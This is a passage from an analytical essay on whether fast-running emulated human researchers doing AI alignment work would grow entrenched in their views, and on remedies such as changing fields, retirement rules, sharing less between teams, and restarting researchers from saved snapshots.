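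**Replacement.** Nobody would die or retire, so the group's opinions could change only through conversion, and would change more slowly. In the earlier example of 100 scientists, 46 would have accepted the theory without turnover, instead of 60.

That calculation may underestimate the loss, because newcomers also influence the people who stay, by writing papers that colleagues read and asking questions that others might not think of. A closed group would have no young people or established scientists from other fields unless somebody added them.

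### Nineteen years to wait for a one-week experiment

To emulated researchers running 1,000 times faster than humans, the outside world would seem to nearly stop. If people outside published 10,000 alignment papers a year, the researchers would see ten new ones per subjective year, or about 400 in a forty-year career. A student who began a four-year doctorate when the researchers started work would finish it 4,000 subjective years later.

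An emulated researcher who read every new paper would still come to rely on old literature. Human scientists' references get older by about a month per year of their careers. The average age of the outside work that emulated researchers knew would rise by nearly a year for each year they worked, because so little new work would appear. They could keep their reference lists up to date by citing one another, but then all the recent papers they read would come from their own group.

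Experiments are the other problem, because the computers running them do not speed up when the researchers do. The table shows how long each wait would feel to the researchers.

| Calendar length of the experiment | Wait at 100 times human speed | Wait at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 1.9 years | 19 years |
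| 3 months | 25 years | 250 years |

Much therefore depends on which experiments the research needs. If a test on a small AI model takes an hour, the researchers can run about eight in a year of their own time, one after another, which is more than many human laboratories manage. If they have to train a large model for three months, centuries of their own time will pass before the result arrives, and the researchers who designed the experiment will long since have moved on to other problems.

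The wait also limits the overall speed-up. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that human researchers would spend thinking, with the remainder spent waiting for experiments. If thinking runs 1,000 times faster and experiments don't, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/1,000)

If researchers thought 1,000 times faster than Wyeth does, a project that is 90 percent thinking would go about 10 times faster, and one that is 99 percent thinking would go about 91 times faster. Even at that speed, Wyeth's hundredfold acceleration would require more than 99 percent of the work to be thinking.

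With enough computing power, the researchers could run many experiments at once and get more evidence after each wait, but they would still need to see an earlier result before designing a test that depended on it. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a newcomer changed sides after three experiments and a veteran after seven. If each experiment took a week and had to follow the previous one, the newcomer would change sides after 57 subjective years and the veteran after 134, though the veteran would be only four weeks behind on the calendar.

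The project could also pause the researchers until the results came in, so they would experience no wait. Their ratio of evidence to thinking would then be much like that of human scientists, but the project would lose most of the speed that made emulation attractive.

If emulated researchers keep thinking while they wait for new experiments, they will probably spend much of the time arguing about evidence they already have. A perfectly rational group could do this without harm, since discussing a result again doesn't make it stronger evidence. Real people may find a view more convincing each time they hear their colleagues defend it. Suppose each year of discussion multiplies a group's odds for its theory by 1.2, without any new evidence. After 19 years, odds of 10 to 1 would have grown to about 320 to 1. If each new experiment favours the rival theory by 3 to 1, the group would now need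 six experiments to change its mind instead of three. The factor of 1.2 is invented, but any factor above 1 would have the same effect over a long enough wait.

### Empirical and conceptual research

The damage from scarce evidence would vary with the kind of research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a clear quantitative measure has improved.
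- In normal science, they ask such things as whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because its methods of checking are strong.
- In conceptual research, they can rely mainly neither on experiments nor on formal proof, and have to judge by "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, in which people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

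He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, but some is conceptual. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he says that success at alignment may require a lot of conceptual research. Examples might be working out what it would mean for a system much more capable than its overseers to remain under their control, or whether good behaviour in today's tests is evidence of good behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test.

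Mathematics would suit fast emulated researchers best. A computer can check many formal proofs in seconds or minutes, and colleagues running at the same speed can check the rest. Researchers attached to a false conjecture would soon give it up if someone found a counterexample. Waiting for experiments would hamper empirical research, but the results could still show researchers that they were wrong.

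Entrenchment would do the most harm in conceptual research. The speed-up seems ideally suited to this work, because researchers who mostly think can get forty years of thinking done in 15 days, but the main check on their conclusions would be whether other members of the group found them convincing. If everyone shared a mistaken assumption, experiments would be unlikely to expose it, and no new students would arrive who didn't already take it for granted. Outsiders would then have to judge forty years of arguments, written in terms the group had invented, by the same unreliable test of whether they seemed convincing.

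It isn't always clear which kind of research a problem needs. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that normal science depends on conceptual work more than he allows. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different published figures. The commenter thought one of the measurements rested on a false assumption, though a strict empiricist might conclude that biology is messy and that measurements depend on the method. Spotting such an assumption takes somebody who doesn't share it, so a closed group could go wrong even on questions that looked purely empirical.

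The plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) starts with AI agents that do empirical work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing evaluations. Carlsmith also recommends automating empirical research first, because it can improve the methods for judging the rest of the research. Starting with empirical work would make sense for emulated researchers too, although their speed would help least with the slowest experiments.

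### The case for expecting open minds

The history of science is good reason to think that emulated researchers could change their minds. Most scientists who saw strong evidence for evolution or plate tectonics accepted the theory within a decade, and a group of emulated researchers would probably respond similarly to equally strong evidence.

Some important evidence also needs no new observations. Astronomers waited sixty years for an explanation of the motion of the moon's perigee, which Clairaut provided by correcting the mathematics. At a speed-up of 1,000, those sixty years would pass in 22 days. For such problems, a group that did not give up on a theory too early could be what is needed.

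Experience seems to bring advantages too. Cui and colleagues found that novelty rises over a career, although Kamal and Baten's comparison of teams suggests the opposite. The career studies give no evidence that researchers run out of ideas within forty years. An emulated researcher would also not have to stop working when their knowledge was broadest.

The chess results also favour emulation, because the organisers could choose whom to copy. Grand Masters found the shorter win that weaker players missed, and a group of the best researchers in several fields might likewise be less likely to overlook better solutions. This assumes that skill in research protects people as skill in chess does, which nobody has tested. Hanson also expects older ems to be more open to experience, more trusting and more composed, although in human studies openness falls in old age.

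Emulated researchers could be free of career pressure. A young geologist in 1960 risked a job by supporting continental drift, and a dental researcher today may need a grant within the year. Emulated researchers with guaranteed computing time would face neither pressure. A project that failed after five years would take up only a small part of a very long career, so they could attempt more difficult work. Tripodi and colleagues found that papers published after tenure were more novel on average, which fits this idea, but also less likely to be highly cited. Emulated researchers might also be less tempted to do careless work, since they would have to live with the consequences for a century.

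Emulated researchers would also have time to study rival theories. At a speed-up of 1,000, a subjective year takes under nine hours of calendar time. A veteran who doubted a new framework could spend a full year working with it and rejoin the main project the next morning. Few human scientists could justify that, and many reject theories they have never worked with. A group of emulated researchers could also pursue several approaches at once, as Kitcher recommended, without delaying the most promising one by more than a day or so.

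The strength of the optimistic case depends on the problem. Scientists have changed their minds quickly when the evidence was strong, and strong evidence would be plentiful in mathematics and in experiments that take minutes, but scarce in conceptual research and in experiments that take weeks. Where it is scarce, the optimistic case relies on the researchers' skill, security and goodwill, and there is little human evidence on whether these are enough.

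### Past the end of the human data

Nobody has observed a hundred-year scientific career. The largest study of careers covers papers published between 1960 and 2020, so it can't follow anyone for more than sixty years. Its main long-term sample consists of scientists who had worked for forty years or more. Emulated researchers would pass sixty subjective years after about 22 days at a speed-up of 1,000, or after about seven months at Wyeth's factor of 100.

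Beyond that point, forecasts depend on how one extends the trend. In Packalen and Bhattacharya's data, the share of papers that built on recent ideas was about 22 percent at the start of a career and 15 percent after forty years. If the share kept falling by the same number of points per year, it would be 4.5 percent after a century and would reach zero after about 126 years. If it kept falling by the same proportion, it would be about 8 percent after a century. If it levelled off at forty years, it would stay at 15 percent. All three curves pass through the same two points, but the first describes a researcher who is nearly closed to new ideas, the second describes one who is somewhat conservative, and the third describes one who is no worse than many professors today.

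The figures would be an uncertain guide to emulated researchers even within the first forty years. The scientists studied had ageing brains, which may have made them less open than an emulation would be. They also had students, visitors, rival laboratories and a steady supply of new papers by strangers, and these may have kept them as open as they were.

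## Keeping a long-running research group open to new ideas

The best-documented remedy for entrenchment is changing fields, since scientists who keep doing so stay less attached to what they learned first. Evidence for the other remedies is thinner. Scientists with younger collaborators cite newer work, but the collaborators may not be the reason. The case for compulsory retirement rests largely on a difference of a few months in the age of the work scientists cite. Splitting researchers into groups that share less with each other helps in some computer models but only slows learning in others. Emulated researchers could restart from earlier saved copies of themselves, but this would erase good changes of mind along with bad habits.

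### Changing fields

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, sorted about three million scientists by how readily they entered new fields. Simply counting the fields in which someone has published would favour people who write a lot, so they measured how fast the count grows:

F ~ N^β

where F is the number of different fields, N is the number of papers, and ~ means "grows in proportion to". The exponent β is higher for scientists who keep entering new fields. Linguists use the same relation for the number of different words in a text, which grows more slowly than the text does.

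Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, and the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23. If each began with one field and followed the formula exactly, Simon would have covered about 28 fields after 100 papers and Abbiendi about three. Lin and colleagues define generalists as the quarter of scientists with the highest β and specialists as the quarter with the lowest.

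They then calculated the chance that a paper from each career year was among the most disruptive 5 percent, using the 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. Late-career generalists were about as likely to write such a paper as early-career specialists. The chance fell with age in every group, although the abstract describes the decline as a feature of scientists who stay in narrow fields. Generalists were already ahead early in their careers, so only part of their late advantage could come from ageing differently.

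The disruption index also mostly measures use of a paper in distant fields, according to Fang and Evans, and a scientist who works in several fields may attract such use anyway. A better sign of openness is that the work generalists cited most over their careers tended to be published later, relative to their first paper, than the work specialists cited most. Even this may partly result from changing fields, because someone who does so every few years has little reason to cite the same paper for forty years.

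Breadth of reading does not seem to explain the advantage. Papers whose references covered more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive, and teams of generalists did better than teams of specialists at every level of breadth. Lin and colleagues suggest that each change of field makes a scientist a newcomer again and loosens old commitments. If they are right, a team of specialists from ten fields would lack the advantage of a team whose members have changed fields themselves.

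Moving between research areas has drawbacks. Generalists published substantially fewer papers a year than specialists throughout their careers. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that across fields, career stages and funding contexts, researchers lose impact when they move away from their earlier work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who switched discipline were already at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations.

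The doctoral study suggests that Lin and colleagues' sample makes generalists look better than they are, because it leaves out everyone who changed fields and then left science. The people who change fields may also be those who would have stayed open to new ideas anyway. Since β summarises a whole career, the comparison cannot show what would happen if a typical specialist were made to change fields.

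The lost time would matter less for emulated researchers. A researcher who spent a quarter of the time in other fields would need about 53 subjective years to do forty years of alignment work, but at a speed-up of 1,000 the extra 13 years would take only about five calendar days. The harder problem is finding a field to move to. A human who moves joins a community that corrects beginners' mistakes, whereas a member of a closed alignment group could learn economics, for example, only from books and the few colleagues who knew it. Members could rotate between branches of alignment research, but those branches might share the assumption that most needed questioning.

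The organisers could instead choose generalists to copy, but generalists' share of new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. Scientists also tend to resemble their doctoral supervisors in β, so a shortage in one generation may carry over to the next. Choosing people by number of publications would tend to exclude the generalists who remain.

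### Younger collaborators and new institutions

Working with younger people is a less drastic way to meet unfamiliar ideas. In their 2022 preprint, Cui and colleagues found that scientists who worked with younger coauthors, moved to a new institution or took up new topics cited newer work than those who did not. They write in the abstract that such choices slow a scientist's intellectual ageing, but their data show only correlations.

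There are other plausible explanations for each of the three results:

- A university may recruit a professor of 55 because she is already working on something current, in which case being up to date causes the move. Young researchers may choose their senior collaborators for the same reason.
- A paper has only one reference list, and the youngest author may have written it. A professor whose student adds ten recent papers has not necessarily read them.
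- New topics have new literatures. Someone who takes up a technique invented five years ago has no twenty-year-old papers about it to cite.

In the preprint's model of 4,677 scientists, the average age of a scientist's references rose by 0.126 years with each year of their career and fell by 0.039 years with each additional team member. At those rates, a scientist would need to add roughly three coauthors every year to keep the average steady, or some 130 over forty years. Larger teams may help a little but are unlikely to cancel the effect of a long career.

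Who works with the beginners seems to matter too. Kamal and Baten ranked 103 common team compositions, each with at least 10,000 papers, by how disruptive their papers were. Beginners were the largest career stage, or tied for largest, in 24 of the top 50, and they were the majority in 15. Beginners' papers were also more disruptive when their coauthors had a record of disruptive work. These are correlations as well, but they suggest that adding one beginner to a team of many veterans may change little.

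The veterans in a group may change its young members instead of being changed by them, since Cui and colleagues found that senior scientists lead younger ones to cite older work. Lingfei Wu, a senior member of that team, now recommends twenty-year-old papers to his students, and thinks this is partly how a field's older work is remembered. Pittwire reports that the team's 2026 article recommends "intergenerational, flat collaborations", meaning groups of mixed ages without a strong hierarchy.

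Living students could hardly keep up with emulations running 1,000 times faster, so the young collaborators would have to be emulations too. If the first scans are of people at the peak of their careers, as Hanson expects, few would be young. Experienced people from other fields might work as well, since the scientists who moved into subfields after a star scientist's death were mostly established outsiders. The organisers could let newcomers work in separate teams with their own computing time, to keep them from absorbing the veterans' assumptions in their first months.

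### Retirement rules

Planck's principle most directly suggests turnover as a remedy. A possible test came in 1994, when American universities could no longer make professors retire at a fixed age. Cui and colleagues (2026) compared the age of references in American and British papers before and after the change, and concluded that it had caused American scientists to cite older literature.

Larrègue and Gingras reject this conclusion. They point out that the estimated difference between the countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years.

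The effect is small, but it is too large to be explained only by professors retiring later. Authors' references get older by about a month with each year of their careers, so the average career age of American authors would have had to rise by 3.6 years more than that of British authors in about five years. Even if nobody had entered or left American science in that time, the average could have risen by only five years, and the rule affected only professors close to retirement. Unless those professors also changed what many younger colleagues cited, the rule could not have produced most of the difference.

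Cui and colleagues examined only about ten years, so Larrègue and Gingras extended the comparison. Using the team's data for 1974 to 2010, they found that the average age of references in American and British papers had been rising since long before 1994, with no visible break that year. The small gap between the two countries began around 1989. In Web of Science papers from 1995 to 2024, references averaged 10 years old for the United States and 9.9 for Britain.

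Larrègue and Gingras also note that the two countries' series are almost perfectly correlated, but this is weaker evidence than the date of the gap, because any two steadily rising series will correlate even if one gradually pulls ahead. The gap appeared five years before the rule, so the rule could not have caused it unless people saw the rule coming.

Larrègue and Gingras point out that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet their research is no more disruptive than that of the United States, as measured by the disruption index. They think the index is invalid, so the comparison is an argument only against people who accept it, and the countries differ in many other ways. Still, there is little sign that compulsory retirement renews a country's science. Clearer effects followed the deaths of star scientists who led small subfields, but most professors who retire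 are not stars.

In an emulated group, retirement would be easy to arrange and reverse, because the organisers could pause a researcher and restart them later. Finding replacements would be much harder. A field of 100 people with forty-year careers takes in two or three newcomers a year. To match that rate at a speed-up of 1,000, the organisers would have to scan about 2,500 new people a year, or seven a day. A run of forty subjective years would need 100 recruits within fifteen days, and practically all of them would have trained before the run began.

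### Teams that share less

Another remedy is to keep parts of a community from hearing everything the others find. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment. Each works on whichever treatment they think is better, and work on the old one reveals nothing about the new one. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who test it, C and D, both happen to get slightly unfavourable results, each of which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

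| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before the tests | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Everyone now favours the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test.

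Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results, and in others everyone saw all the results. The circles settled on the better method more often but took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six researchers, networks with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower. Well-connected groups made mistakes because one run of unlucky results reached everyone at once. When only one researcher was still using the better method, a highly connected group was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to have nobody using it in the next round.

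*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings, varying the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, against 0.5 for the other, and the group size from 4 to 100. Less communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two methods were almost equally good. Otherwise it just slowed learning.

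A larger gap between the methods leaves fewer misleading results to contain. Suppose a researcher tries the better method 1,000 times. If its true success rate is 0.501, there will be fewer than 500 successes about 46 percent of the time, making the better method look worse. At a rate of 0.55, this will happen less than once in a thousand times. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the models show what might happen in a real community and should prompt further research, especially where a result holds across many settings.

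Philosophers often illustrate the danger of shared mistakes with peptic ulcers. Doctors largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers in the mid-twentieth century, and the usual explanation is one large, influential study by the gastroenterologist Palmer. Researchers later returned to the idea and found the bacterium responsible for most ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) re-examined that account in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*. If doctors had other reasons to give up on bacteria, the case is weak evidence that sharing results is dangerous.

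Separate teams could suit emulated researchers partly because slower agreement adds little calendar time when the work consists of thinking. Conceptual alignment research also resembles the difficult conditions in which Zollman's effect appears, where researchers are few and evidence is weak. But in his model, every trial gives noisy but unbiased evidence of how well a method works, while an argument that convinces colleagues may give no such evidence. When experiments have clear results, groups in the models do best by sharing everything.

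A more basic problem is that separation protects a group against agreeing too early, whereas an entrenched group changes its mind too late. As Rosenstock and colleagues explain, Zollman later found that researchers with more extreme starting beliefs also kept a useful diversity of opinion for longer. Entrenched researchers are already protected against early agreement, and isolating them would slow them further. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a veteran needed seven experiments to change sides. A veteran who heard about only one experiment in three would change sides only after 21. If the experiments ran one after another and each took a week, that would take about 400 subjective years instead of 134. Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a successful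 theory.

There may be an easier way to keep some variety. *Better than Best* models researchers searching for a solution with many interacting parts, where small improvements can lead to a dead end. Groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available, because copying the best one narrows the search at once. An emulated group could adopt the first rule without hiding any results, by encouraging members to learn from several approaches better than their own instead of all joining the most successful team. But this result also comes from a model, and members would have to be able to tell which approaches were better.

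### Restarting from snapshots

The organisers of an emulated research group could save a snapshot of each researcher at the start and return to it whenever the researcher seemed to have become too set in their ways, which human science has never been able to do. The fresh copy would have none of the habits acquired since the snapshot, but it would have to learn what the group had done in the meantime.

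If a copy needs two subjective years to catch up after each restart, and the organisers restart it every ten, it loses a fifth of its time. The table gives the share of time lost at other intervals, and the calendar time needed for forty years of productive work at a speed-up of 1,000.

| Interval between restarts (subjective years) | Share of time spent catching up | Calendar time for forty productive years |
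|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 24 days |
| 10 | 20% | 18 days |
| 20 | 10% | 16 days |
| 40 | 5% | 15 days |

Restarting a copy takes little calendar time, but catching up would probably take longer with each restart, because the group's own work adds to the burden of knowledge. If the first restart required two years of study and each later one required a year more, the ninth would require ten years, and the copy would be due for another restart before it had done any research.

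Restarting also cannot undo anything from before the scan. The work that scientists cite most usually dates from just before their first papers, so someone scanned at 50 may already have relied on a favourite framework for 25 years. Every fresh copy would have the same training and the same preference for that framework.

Restarts would also erase changes of mind. In the earlier example of a community of 100, 20 accepted a new theory at the start, and 46 would have accepted it by the end if nobody had left. The table shows what happens if the organisers replace 30 researchers near the end of the period, before the new arrivals have time to change their minds.

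| What happens to the 30 places | Accepters among the 30 | Accepters among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researchers stay | 14 | 46 |
| Fresh copies of the same researchers take over | 6 | 38 |
| Newcomers who mostly accept the theory take over | 28 | 60 |

The fresh copies return to the opinions they held at the start, so the group loses some of its progress. They would learn about the new evidence while catching up, and some would probably accept the theory. But restarting would increase support only if more than 14 of the 30 accepted it, meaning that fresh copies were easier to persuade than the veterans they replaced. That could happen if the veterans had become entrenched. If the veterans had changed their minds at a reasonable pace, the group would gain nothing from restarting them.

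Fresh copies might be more useful for testing whether researchers have become entrenched. The organisers could start a copy from the original snapshot and give it the veteran's evidence but not the veteran's conclusions. Since both began as the same person, they should reach roughly the same conclusions, and a large, repeated gap would suggest that one of them was misreading the evidence. Human researchers cannot run this test because nobody can copy their earlier selves.

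The test would not show who was wrong, because the veteran might understand a subtle point that the copy had not learned in two years of study. It would also be hard to give the copy the evidence without the group's interpretation of it. After decades of work, the group's records would describe most results in terms of its own framework, and the copy might trust them more readily because it recognised the author's way of thinking. The copy would need original data and the strongest arguments for rival theories, preferably written by people who believed those theories.

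### Staggered starts and rival schools

If the organisers restarted a whole group at once, nobody would remember how the work had gone, and nobody would extend it during the two years spent catching up. They could avoid this by restarting ten of every 100 researchers each year. About 20 would then be catching up at any time while the other 80 worked. The group would still lose a fifth of its time, but newcomers could ask colleagues who remembered the earlier work.

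Those colleagues would also teach them the prevailing framework. Planck thought a new idea's success depended greatly on how schools taught it, and veterans who trained every new copy could pass on an old idea just as effectively. The organisers might keep new copies apart for the first two years, then bring them into the main group while their questions were still fresh. This would be a limited version of Zollman's separation, and the group would not have to do without their work for decades.

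Restarting copies of the same people at staggered times would still produce only the same opinions at different stages. Copying people trained in rival schools would add frameworks that restarting the original members could not. This could matter because newcomers who already accept a theory shift the group without anyone having to convert, as the third row of the last table shows.

In that example, the new theory is the better one. If the rival school were wrong, the same 28 newcomers would push the group towards a mistake, and the organisers would not know this in advance. It would be safer to include several schools in modest numbers, so that the group pursued different approaches without giving most of its effort to a weak one. Members of different schools might still talk past one another, as Kuhn said supporters of different paradigms do. Each school could also become entrenched in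 its own framework over the decades, so the group would stay diverse but no individual would become more open. Restarting some members of every school would limit this, with the drawback already described.

A group chosen today could represent only the schools that exist today, which may not include the right one. New schools would have to come from within the group or from people who trained after it started. The organisers could pause the group to allow for this. If each forty-year run took fifteen days and a one-year pause followed it, the group would still average about 38 times human speed. During the pause, outsiders could criticise its work, run experiments that take months, and recruit researchers who had never belonged to it.
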